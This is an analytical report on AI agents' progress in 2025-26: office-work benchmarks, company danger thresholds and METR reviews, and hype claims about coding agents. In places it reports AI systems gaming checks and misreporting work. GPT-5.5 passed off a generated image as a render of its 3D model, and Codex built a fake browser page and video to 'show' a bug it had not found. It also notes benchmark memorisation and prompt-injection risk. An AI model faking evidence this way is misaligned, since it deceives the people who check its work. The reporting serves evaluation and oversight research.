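In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, Willison (2026) called Claude Code a "general agent" disguised as a developer tool. He reasoned that it could help with any task that someone can do with code or terminal commands, which covers almost everything on a computer. Lambert made a similar point in Interconnects, reporting that people were starting to use Claude Code for their email, calendars and notes.

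Suppose the owner of the online shop wants to know which products lost money last year. The sales are in a spreadsheet and the suppliers' invoices are PDFs in a folder. A coding agent can write a short program that extracts the amounts from the invoices, matches them to the sales and saves the answer as a new spreadsheet. The owner never has to look at the program. But the agent would have more trouble retouching the product photographs, because someone has to judge the result by eye. It also couldn't account for a discount that a supplier had agreed to by phone.

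Tests of professional work support the claim. Snorkel AI, a company that builds tests for AI, ranks agents on 122 professional tasks from 55 sub-industries. Seven of the ten best results come from models running in coding harnesses such as Codex and Claude Code. In June 2026, The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* reported that GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of another set of professional tasks in Codex and 21.1% in OpenClaw, a harness for a general personal assistant.

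Not every programming tool is this flexible. Staufer and colleagues left GitHub Copilot out of their index because they considered it a tool for coding only. Most people who connected agents to other services were still programmers. In the analysis of MCP tools that Canale and Soulis cite, software development accounted for 90% of downloads up to February 2026.

### Cowork and OpenClaw

Anthropic launched Cowork on 12 January 2026, after noticing that programmers used Claude Code for much more than programming. The user gives Claude access to a folder, where it can read, edit and create files. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) gives the examples of sorting and renaming downloads, turning screenshots into a spreadsheet of expenses, and drafting a report from scattered notes. Cowork can also use outside services through connectors, and websites through Chrome. It asks the user before taking significant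 actions.

At first, only subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month could use it, and only on a Mac. Anthropic extended it to its cheaper Pro plan on 16 January, to business plans a week later and to Windows on 10 February.

Willison tried Cowork on the day it came out. He asked it to find unpublished drafts from the past three months and suggest which were closest to ready. It found 46 drafts, ran 44 searches of his website and recommended three drafts. He was pleased with the answer, although one of the three had already appeared elsewhere. He concluded that Cowork was essentially Claude Code with a friendlier interface, running in a virtual machine that kept it away from the rest of his files. It used Opus 4.5, which had been available for seven weeks. Cowork therefore gave office workers new access to an existing model, much as Claude Code had for programmers who had only used a chat window.

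OpenClaw gave its users broader access. It is an open-source assistant created by Peter Steinberger, the programmer who dated the big step in coding to GPT-5.2. It runs on the user's computer, takes requests through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, and works with models from several companies. Canale and Soulis quote security researchers who warn that such personal agents "can run shell commands, read and write files, and execute scripts". Unless the user sets up a sandbox, OpenClaw can do almost anything the user's account can. Staufer and colleagues wrote that it had helped raise both attention to agents and concern about them to new highs in early 2026.

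Wider access also exposes people who know less about the risks. Anthropic advised Cowork's users to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. Willison thought it unfair to ask that of people who don't program.

### Working a desktop by screen and mouse

Three tests measured how well agents could do computer work other than programming. The table gives a leading score on each test in four periods. The GDPval scores count wins and ties against human experts.

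| Test | September–October 2025 | November–December 2025 | February–March 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 61.4% (Sonnet 4.5) | 66.3% (Opus 4.5) | 75.0% (GPT-5.4) | 86.0% (Fable 5) |
| GDPval | 47.6% (Opus 4.1) | 70.9% (GPT-5.2) | 83.0% (GPT-5.4) | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (Manus) | 3.75% (Opus 4.5) | 4.2% (Opus 4.6) | 15.8% (Fable 5) |

OSWorld has 369 tasks in desktop programs, websites and files. A program checks the final state of the computer to decide whether the agent succeeded. According to Steel.dev, a site that tracks AI tests, people complete 72.36% of the tasks, while the best model in the original paper completed 12.24%.

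Greverse reports that Claude models' scores on OSWorld rose from 28.0% in February 2025 to 72.5% a year later, level with people. Most of the gain came before the winter. Anthropic reported 61.4% for Sonnet 4.5 in September, and Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)* lists 66.3% for Opus 4.5. The score rose by nearly five percentage points a month until September, then by two to three points a month until February. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) puts the best score at about 30% as late as July 2025, which would make the rise before autumn even steeper. Opus 4.5 does not stand out as a jump, though some slowing is natural as the easier tasks run out.

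OpenAI's models improved later than Claude. Greverse lists GPT-5.2 at 38.2%, and GPT-5.4 scored 75.0% three months later. Part of this increase may come from how testers ran the models, since Wizwand lists GPT-5.2 at only 8.6% in a different evaluation. Still, users of OpenAI's models could have noticed a large improvement in early 2026 that Claude users had seen the previous year.

By August 2026, Fable 5 had scored 86.0% and the best specialised agent 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). But the typical OSWorld task takes a person only about two minutes. *OSWorld2.0* replaced these tasks with 108 longer workflows, such as filing an insurance claim, which take people a median of 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of them, and scored 54.8% with credit for partial progress. Clark reports that agents struggled most when they had to track many items, resolve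 conflicting information or adapt to changing requirements.

Later models did better. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2* lists Claude Opus 5 as completing 31.4% of tasks and scoring 68.3% with partial credit. The completion rate matters more to someone who wants to hand over a whole job. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% with partial credit on the tasks that don't need the internet.

### Professional documents

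GDPval shows the clearest break in late 2025. Patwardhan and colleagues asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a sales quote or a report on an insurance claim. Other experts then compared unlabeled work by a model and a human professional. The full test has 1,320 tasks, of which 220 are public.

Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, matched or beat the professionals in 47.6% of comparisons, the best result in the original study. In December GPT-5.2 reached 70.9%, a gain of 23 percentage points in about four months, or five to six points a month. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to Opus 4.1, the best score had risen by two or three points a month.

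The size of OpenAI's own gain is less certain. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 Thinking Beats Experts in 70.9% of Professional Tasks* reports a score of 38.8% for GPT-5, so the gain would be 32 points, but it doesn't make clear whether that score includes ties, as GPT-5.2's 70.9% does. If it doesn't, it should be compared with the 50% of tasks that GPT-5.2 won outright, and the gain is only 11 points. The comparison with Opus 4.1 doesn't have this problem, because both figures include ties.

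Some of the improvement may have been in presentation. GPT-5 lost comparisons mainly because of formatting errors, and more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a prompt that told the model to check its work by converting each file to an image. The black squares disappeared, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five points. A developer that trained its next model to make the same checks could have gained several points without improving the model's professional knowledge, though cleaner formatting would still be useful to someone who has to send the document to a client.

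GDPval has little room left to show progress. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports scores of 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 84.9% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version, in which an AI judge compares models with one another instead of with people. Claude Opus 5.5 leads the firm's *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, but the model's score can't be converted into a share of comparisons won against professionals.

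### Whole freelance projects

Agents look much less capable on the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which contains 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, mostly for clients on the website Upwork. The projects include product animations, floor plans, music and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the agent's work passes.

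Scores on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* show no sign of a break between autumn 2025 and early spring. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, a commercial product called Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects in 240. The index lists GPT-5.2 at the same rate and Opus 4.5 at 3.75%, or about nine projects. Opus 4.5 was also tested under better conditions than the first agents. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, report that the original runs had a one-hour limit and lacked much of the necessary software, and that the testers had improved both before they tried Opus 4.5. Its successor, Opus 4.6, reached only 4.2% when it ran in Cowork.

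The rise came later. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported scores of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5. The center, a non-profit research group that runs the index with the data company Scale AI, had again improved the harness, and now ran the models in Claude Code or Codex with a tool for controlling the screen and more than 30 professional applications. Each agent had up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent criticised its work so that it could revise it.

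These changes make it hard to tell how much of the rise since February came from the models. The doubling between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is stronger evidence that the model improved, because both had the same basic set-up. The comparison is still imperfect because Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had $50, though the larger budget partly made up for Fable 5's higher price per token.

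### Why programming improved first

A program can be run and tested automatically, so the agent can check its work and its developer can reward good work during training. Most office work can't be tested this way. On GDPval, human experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time about which deliverable was better, and OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

The Center for AI Safety tried to build an automatic judge for freelance projects. It tuned the judge to match human verdicts on older models, then used it on new ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human evaluators did. In one project, GPT-5.5 made a poor 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that didn't come from the 3D model. Catching this required inspecting the 3D file. Training a model with such a judge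 might reward convincing fakes.

Visual work is also harder for models than text. Agents often produced amateurish drawings or changed a house's design from one view to the next. Quality was a problem in 45.6% of the failed projects that Scale Labs analysed. Agents can't check for a flaw like cheap-looking prongs on a ring with a simple command, the way a coding agent can search for a misspelt name.

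GDPval also puts everything the model needs into the prompt and reference files, and excludes tasks that depend on talking to people, proprietary software or a lot of unwritten knowledge. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave the models less context, their performance fell. Brand and Burnham contrast GDPval with APEX-Agents, a test of work in banking, consulting and corporate law, where agents have to find the relevant documents among files from unrelated projects. The APEX-Agents tasks take people about two hours, compared with seven for GDPval, but the best score in February 2026 was only 30%. The test's designers deliberately made the tasks hard for models, so missing or cluttered context explains only part of the difference.

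Code bases suit agents better in this respect because programmers already write down much of what an agent needs to know. A code base contains the program, its tests, its history and often the reasons for past changes. An accountant, by contrast, may never have written down why they treat one client differently.

The argument about compounding errors also applies less well to this kind of work, because agents' success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as the time a freelancer had needed for the project increased. The Center for AI Safety notes that agents could finish in minutes some jobs that take people hours, but still couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly. Making an agent more reliable won't help much on a project that requires a skill the agent lacks.

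### Did the same gains arrive a few months later?

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes the newsletter Import AI, thinks the gains are spreading to the rest of the economy. He cites rising scores on the Remote Labor Index and expects scores on OSWorld 2.0 to climb as they did on the original test. He believes AI is gaining economically useful abilities faster than people can find new work in which they have an advantage. If he is right, programming was the first kind of work to benefit, and other professions were a few months behind.

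The scores support the view that the change reached other computer work. Agents passed the human baseline on OSWorld in February 2026, and the best automation rate for freelance projects almost quadrupled between then and July. Brand and Burnham had predicted in February that further progress on such tests would change other professions the way coding agents had changed programming, with people spending less time doing tasks themselves and more time planning, delegating and checking.

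But the delay wasn't a few months for every kind of work. Agents got better at documents at the same time as programming, and at desktop use earlier. For freelance projects, the delay was longer than the quadrupling suggests, because clients would still have rejected about 84% of Fable 5's work. By the simple break-even formula, an agent that succeeds 16% of the time saves time only if instructing it and checking its work take less than 16% of the time the job takes by hand. That may be true of a 30-hour animation, but few people would hand over most of their work to an agent with that success rate.

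A broader study, published by Mertens and colleagues in July 2026, found that AI was improving continuously across many kinds of text-based task, with little evidence of abrupt jumps in a few. It drew on more than 60,000 evaluations of AI's work on over 6,000 tasks. It included only tasks that a language model could plausibly do, so it can't show when agents became able to edit a video or use an unfamiliar program.

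### The fall in software shares

Shares in software companies fell sharply in early 2026. Some of the steepest falls came at the start of February, days after Anthropic released plug-ins that adapted Cowork to legal work and other professions. Cowork had caused alarm since its launch. The day after the launch, Nolan (2026) reported in the *Fortune* article *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* that Cowork could threaten dozens of startups.

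A share price depends on the profits people expect over many years, so the fall shows that investors had become more pessimistic but doesn't show that agents could already replace these companies' products. In the same month, Opus 4.6 in Cowork produced acceptable work on about one in 24 freelance projects.

Investors also had reason to worry that companies with good coding agents might write their own software instead of buying it. Canale and Soulis cite press reports of a 2026 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, in which almost one respondent in three said their employer had turned down a software purchase because it could build the product itself with coding agents. Coding agents could therefore reduce software companies' sales even if they never got good at anything except programming.

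## Did any model cross the danger thresholds that AI companies had set?

None of the models that programmers praised in late 2025 crossed its developer's threshold for automating AI research. Such thresholds, which AI companies set in their safety policies, are levels of ability at which the companies promise stronger safeguards. Claude Opus 4.5 came close enough that Anthropic could no longer use tests alone to rule out that it had crossed the threshold, so the company also relied on the opinions of 18 staff members.

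### How the companies defined the thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect in May 2025, defines a *capability threshold* as a level of ability, chosen in advance, at which existing safeguards would no longer be enough. A model reaches one threshold, AI R&D-4, when it can "fully automate" the job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. It reaches the next, AI R&D-5, when it can roughly double the speed of AI progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two average years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic worries that AI that does AI research could speed up progress until safety testing can't keep pace. The policy requires Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless the company can show otherwise.

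OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It is "Critical" if it can do AI research entirely by itself, or if for several months it cuts the time needed to develop a new generation of models to a fifth.

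Anthropic and OpenAI both start with automated tests, each with a score that signals that a model may have crossed a threshold. People then weigh all the evidence. At Anthropic, one team writes a report, another criticises it, and the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. Outside experts may advise, but the companies classify their own models.

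### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR examined GPT-5.1-Codex-Max over two weeks in November 2025. It looked for signs of two dangers: AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, and *rogue replication*, in which AI acquires resources and keeps itself running despite efforts to shut it down. METR judged the model a low-risk incremental improvement. The model's time horizon was on trend, and METR found no risk-critical change in what it could reach and do.

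METR called an improvement "incremental" if it was no greater than the one from o3 to GPT-5, so an incremental gain could still be fairly large and easy for a programmer to notice.

METR also estimated how far OpenAI might get in the next six months. It calculated a range of plausible growth rates from past models, assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days earlier, and took a result near the top of the range. This gave a time horizon of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR used 20 hours as a cautious upper limit. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 came close to the 13-hour estimate in February, reaching about 12 hours, though on a newer set of tasks and with very wide margins of error.

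METR thought that even 20 hours would not be dangerous, because agents usually do worse in real situations than on tests. Some agents that could solve hour-long programming problems had made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also failed all five attempts at each of two long projects, a stargazing guide and a text adventure game, just as GPT-5 had.

The assessment was not fully independent. METR relied on unverified statements from OpenAI, including that the company had shared every technique known to drastically improve the model's performance. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report. METR said they had not changed its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the work as formal oversight. The assessment was also finished before Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 came out, so it does not cover the two models that most witnesses named.

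### Claude Opus 4.5

When companies release a new model, they usually publish a *system card* that describes how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 concludes that the model did not cross AI R&D-4. Anthropic had previously based such conclusions on automated tests. A model that failed these tests clearly couldn't replace a researcher, but passing them was inconclusive, and Opus 4.5 passed most of them.

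| Test | Pass mark | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up a piece of low-level AI code | 100 times as fast | 252 times at best, and above 100 on average |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4 times as fast | 16.5 times |
| Complete small research projects | Score of 0.6 | 0.604 |
| Forecast a time series, hard version | Match an expert's error of 5.3 | 5.71 (higher is worse) |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language | 90% of complex checks | 69% |

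Anthropic estimated that a person would need about 40 hours to pass the compiler test. Most of the tests that Opus 4.5 passed represented a day's work or less. Opus 4.5 also solved 21 of 45 harder problems from SWE-bench Verified, just under the 50% threshold Anthropic had set for an earlier warning level.

Since the tests could no longer rule out that Opus 4.5 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic also surveyed 18 technical staff, most of them among its 30 heaviest users of Claude Code. Each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks. Their median estimate of how much it raised their productivity was 100%, and a few much larger estimates pulled the mean up to 220%. Two people described the model as a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with significant caveats, but none of the 18 thought it had crossed the threshold.

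Anthropic argued that a junior researcher's role requires much more than completing short tasks. It expected Opus 4.5 to lose coherence over several weeks of work, and to fall short of a junior researcher at investigating problems, communicating and judging a situation. Staff reported that the model excelled at well-specified tasks but didn't grasp the wider goal. Anthropic added that a model with a very effective harness might not be far from the threshold.

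Anthropic was also less certain than it wanted to be about whether Opus 4.5 had crossed a separate threshold for biological weapons. In one trial, experts who used the model scored 1.97 times as high as a control group, just under the doubling that Anthropic had set as a warning sign. Anthropic concluded that the model was still below the threshold because the experts' plans contained critical errors.

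### GPT-5.2

OpenAI concluded with less hesitation that GPT-5.2 had no plausible chance of reaching its High threshold for self-improvement (*Update to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). GPT-5.2 performed at about the same level as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. That earlier model had shown what OpenAI called modest improvement on its tests and had also fallen short of High.

OpenAI based this on four tests. GPT-5.2 set a record on the first, in which a model has to reproduce changes that OpenAI's staff had made to the company's code. It did about as well as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in machine-learning competitions and scored one percentage point lower at replicating research papers. In the last test, a model has to explain what caused 20 real problems at OpenAI, each of which had taken a team more than a day to solve. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max still had the best score, at 8%.

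These results fit much of the programmers' testimony. The models had become very good at writing a change that someone had described, but they could rarely work out what had gone wrong in a large research project. The comparison with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max may also explain why OpenAI did not report the big step that Steinberger saw between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Codex-Max had already beaten GPT-5.1 on every self-improvement test, so part of that step may have come with its release in November.

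### Why didn't a decisive change register?

The main reason is that the thresholds were far higher than the level at which an agent becomes useful. An agent that needs 20 minutes of instructions and checking on a one-hour task can save time even if it often fails, but even if it never failed, it would make the programmer only three times as fast. METR's danger level was a tenfold speedup. METR thought this would need almost full automation, because checking and correcting code in detail often takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it. AI R&D-4 also required an agent to replace a person completely. An agent that does most of a researcher's programming falls short of that if someone still has to choose the tasks and notice when the results make no sense.

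Opus 4.5 did much better than earlier Claude models on Anthropic's research tasks, and it was the first to make the low-level code more than 200 times as fast. These results changed how Anthropic decided whether the model had crossed the threshold, but the decision could still only be yes or no.

The tests also measured models more than the products that programmers used. METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max mainly in its own harness. The model's estimated time horizon in Codex was less than an hour, and METR suspected that Codex was designed for a different way of working. OpenAI's framework covers new agents and major new features as well as models. But neither company had a threshold for how many people use a tool or how much they delegate to it, so heavier use after a price cut or over the Christmas holiday could not have crossed one.

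Anthropic's survey was an exception, because staff tried Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. Most said they would rather lose the new model than lose Claude Code, and Anthropic concluded that the harness contributed more to their productivity than the model did. That doesn't mean the harness caused the change in November, because staff who lost Opus 4.5 could still use an older model in Claude Code, but losing Claude Code would mean losing the whole tool.

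### Was a staff survey enough?

A survey of 18 people is weak evidence for this decision. They worked for the company that wanted to release the model, and developers in METR's first trial had badly misjudged how much AI helped them. The survey's criteria were also lenient. The survey would count as evidence that the model could not replace a junior researcher if fewer than half of the participants thought it could and their median estimate of the productivity gain was below threefold. The first condition would be met even if eight of the 18 thought the model could replace a junior researcher.

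The actual result was much clearer, because no participant called Claude a full replacement. The participants were also heavy users who knew what the tool could do. But two of them called Claude a near-complete replacement, so the result depends heavily on the word "fully".

Anthropic relied on a survey again for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* pointed out that Anthropic's judgment now rested primarily on the answers of 16 staff members, because the model had passed most of the tests. In his post *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release the model under the existing safeguards, but he thought the process was "breaking down" and would not reliably give the right answer for Opus 5.

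Anthropic had largely conceded that its tests were becoming less useful. It said it might build longer ones but would probably have to rely more on expert judgment, as it already did for other risks. It also promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. AI R&D-4 would require this kind of argument anyway, so Anthropic could comply with its policy without deciding exactly when a model crossed that threshold. The change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 dates the first of these reports to 10 February, five days after the model's release.

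OpenAI disclosed less about how it decides. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, points out that the framework gives no details of the tests. The framework defines the High threshold by a model's impact on OpenAI's researchers, but none of the four tests for GPT-5.2 measured that impact. Neither passing all four nor failing most of them would therefore show how much a model speeds up research.

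Crossing either threshold would have changed little. AI R&D-4 required a security standard that Anthropic was already applying to Opus 4.5, plus a written argument that the model's own goals did not pose an unacceptable risk. Anthropic believed it could make that argument, though it had done only a preliminary check. For OpenAI, a High rating in self-improvement required only stronger security, which the company already needed because it was treating GPT-5.2 as High in biology. The companies therefore had little to gain from rating these models too low, beyond avoiding an alarming announcement.

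### Later models

OpenAI continued to class its models below High in self-improvement through the summer of 2026, including GPT-5.3-Codex in February (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026) and all three GPT-5.6 models in July (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). It classed the GPT-5.6 models as High in biology and cybersecurity. In September, GPT-6 Astra became the company's first model to reach Critical, though in cybersecurity rather than self-improvement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

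Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, and by July the policy was built around regular risk reports, with provisions for outside review (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, 2026). In July, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed the revised threshold for AI research and was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers.

In October, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had until late 2025. Anthropic's old AI R&D-5 threshold was also a doubling in the pace of progress, but relative to the pace between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic measured that progress in *effective compute*, which counts better methods as extra computing power. METR used a different measure and a later baseline, so its estimate doesn't show whether any model would have crossed the old threshold.

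## How can a real gain be told from hype?

Several famous claims about coding agents from the winter of 2025–26 describe real achievements but compare them with the wrong thing, or with nothing. Five questions help to work out how much of such a claim to believe:

- Who gains if people believe it?
- What did the person count, and against what baseline?
- Did the harness stay the same?
- Has anyone independent checked the result?
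- Could the claim have turned out false?

A bad answer shows what evidence is missing, though the claim may still be true. SemiAnalysis's forecast for Claude Code's share of commits was almost certainly wrong, but it does well on the last question because it gave a number and a date that could be checked against events.

### 259 pull requests in thirty days

On 27 December 2025 Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, posted that he had merged 259 pull requests in the previous thirty days (reproduced in Willison, 2025). They contained 497 commits, which added 40,000 lines and removed 38,000. He said that Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, had written every line.

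Cherny's employer sells Claude Code, and his thirty days began three days after Opus 4.5 came out. That is a reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't show that he made the numbers up. Cherny averaged almost nine pull requests a day, while active developers at the company that He and colleagues studied averaged 44 a month even in April 2026. His pull requests weren't tiny either, averaging about 150 lines added and 150 removed.

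But he gave no figure for October, when he had an older model. If he merged 200 pull requests that month, Opus 4.5 made little difference to him, and if he merged 50, it may have made a lot. It is also unclear what the changes achieved. The code grew by only about 2,000 lines, which could mean a thorough clean-up or a lot of code that agents wrote and soon replaced. "Every line" describes who typed the code, not how much work got done, so a programmer who rejects half of what an agent writes could truthfully say the same.

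Cherny also worked in an unusual way. According to The Decoder's *Google engineer says Claude Code built in one hour what her team* (2026), he ran several copies of Claude at once, planned most tasks with the agent first, and always gave it a way to check its own work, which he thought doubled or tripled the quality. His figures show what an expert could get from the tool, but an ordinary customer should expect less.

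Epoch AI has tried a better measure than counting pull requests. It had three leading AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each of 7,524 merged pull requests from OpenAI's public Codex project. On a small but growing share of days, a contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by these estimates. Splitting a change into pieces shouldn't inflate this measure much, and the data start in April 2025, so they include the baseline that Cherny left out. But the method depends on AI models' guesses, and it measures how long the code would take to reproduce, not whether it was worth writing.

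### A year's work in an hour

Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google, said in early January that her team had been trying since the previous year to build a system that coordinates many AI agents. By her account, she described the problem to Claude Code in three paragraphs and it "generated what we built last year in an hour" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Dogan had no commercial reason to praise a rival's product, and she knew the subject well enough to judge the result. Both facts make her claim more credible than Cherny's, but its baseline is misleading. On 4 January she explained that Google had built several versions of the system over the year, each with drawbacks, and that none had clearly won. She had prompted the agent with the best surviving ideas, and it produced a "toy version" that was a useful starting point but wasn't ready for real use.

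Dogan's team spent a year finding out which designs worked, and the agent then took an hour to write a small version of a design that came out of that work. It would be fairer to compare that hour with the time Dogan would have needed to write the same toy version by hand. That might have been days or weeks, so the gain would still be large. Dogan wrote that it takes years to learn which ideas last, and that rebuilding them is now trivial.

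Her experience shows that an agent could do this by January, but it can't show that anything changed in November, because she didn't give the same prompt to an older model.

Prices can mislead in the same way. According to Willison's collection, Paul Ford wrote in *The New York Times* that he used Claude Code to do a data project for a friend, and that he would once have charged $350,000 for it. That price assumed a team of four working for four to six months. The friend might never have paid it, so the saving is real only for a customer who would have.

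### A compiler built by agents

In February 2026 Anthropic published a much more ambitious example. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents using Opus 4.6 in Claude Code wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. They produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build Linux for three kinds of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

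This claim could easily have failed, because a broken compiler won't produce a version of Linux that starts. Anthropic also released the code, so anyone could check it. Carlini listed many of the faults himself. The compiler borrowed some parts from GCC, a standard open-source compiler, including one needed to start Linux on ordinary PCs. The programs it produced ran slowly. Towards the end, new features and repairs often broke existing features, and despite trying hard, he couldn't fix several of the remaining problems.

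The agents built the compiler only partly on their own. Nobody guided them step by step, but Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and feedback they relied on. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug while compiling Linux, he set up a test that compiled most of the files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler, so that each agent could look for a different bug. Few software projects have an existing program like GCC to check new work against.

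Outsiders soon tested the compiler on new programs. Regehr (2026), an expert on testing compilers, discusses a trial with two tools that generate random programs. The compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one tool and 5 of 101 from the other, much higher error rates than the 1% on the suites that the agents had worked to pass. These tools are designed to expose bugs, so ordinary programs should fail less often. Still, Regehr judged the compiler beyond a student's course project but nowhere near the standard of professional ones.

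Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, was more impressed. In his review of the code, *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), he called the compiler a milestone because an AI system had kept a whole engineering project coherent. His verdict is compatible with Regehr's, because Regehr was judging whether anyone should use the compiler and Lattner was judging what it shows about AI.

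The most useful evidence about late 2025 is a side remark by Carlini, who had set the same project for all the Claude 4 models. Opus models before 4.5 could barely produce a working compiler. In November, Opus 4.5 was the first to produce one that passed large test suites, but that compiler couldn't compile any large real program. Opus 4.6 produced one that could in February. Neither Cherny nor Dogan offered a before-and-after comparison like this on a single task. The comparison would be stronger if Carlini had published scores for the earlier attempts and confirmed that the harness stayed the same. It also suggests that the improvement in February was at least as important as the one in November.

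The AI company Cursor had reported a similar project in January, a web browser built by coding agents. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) quotes Cursor's description of hundreds of agents writing over a million lines of code. Cursor presented the browser as written from scratch, but other programmers objected that it relied on parts of Servo, an existing browser engine. The line count can't settle that dispute because it doesn't show how much of the browser's difficult functionality comes from Servo.

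### Faults in coding benchmarks

Benchmarks avoid some of these problems because every model gets the same tasks and can fail them. But the tasks can be faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores in February on the best-known coding test.

One fault of the benchmark is that some of its tests reject correct solutions, which makes scores too low. From the 500 problems, OpenAI picked 138 that its model o3 had not solved consistently and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In one case, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, but the problem description didn't mention that name, so correct solutions that used another name failed. In another, the description covered one bug, but the tests checked fixes for three. The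 faulty problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

The other fault made scores too high. The problems come from public projects, which AI developers use as training data, so a model may have been trained on the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about the problems, and all three reproduced details of some of them. Opus 4.5 reproduced the exact four lines that one fix had changed and quoted a code comment from the same file word for word. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting that the description never mentioned, and the model's reasoning identified the later version of the software that had introduced the setting.

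These faults make small differences between the late-2025 models hard to interpret. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible for it, and it beat GPT-5.1 by fewer than 20. But GPT-5.1 may have solved many of the same 31, so the lead could still be real.

Developers also usually choose the harness they test their models in. In February 2026 the team behind SWE-bench ran the leading models in the same small harness (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). GPT-5.2 scored 72.8%, seven points below the figure OpenAI had announced. Sonnet 4.5 also scored 72.8%, solving 20 fewer problems than Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.5, although METR estimated that its time horizon was more than twice as long. By then the test was nearly useless for comparing the best models, so a flat score on it isn't evidence that progress had stopped.

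OpenAI recommended a harder test, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the test's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some have tests so weak that an incomplete solution passes, but most have flaws that should make them harder. By OpenAI's lower count, a model that failed all of these harder tasks would score at most about 77%. The top model scored higher, so it must have passed some tests that OpenAI considered unfair, either by a lucky guess or because it had seen the code before.

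An agent can also satisfy a check without doing the work. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes asking Codex in 2025 to find the change that had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, Codex named a plausible change and produced a video in which the feature worked before that change and failed after it. Luu couldn't reproduce the bug by hand. Codex had built an artificial browser page that imitated it. A grader who only watched the video would have marked the task as solved.

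### Would a maintainer accept the code?

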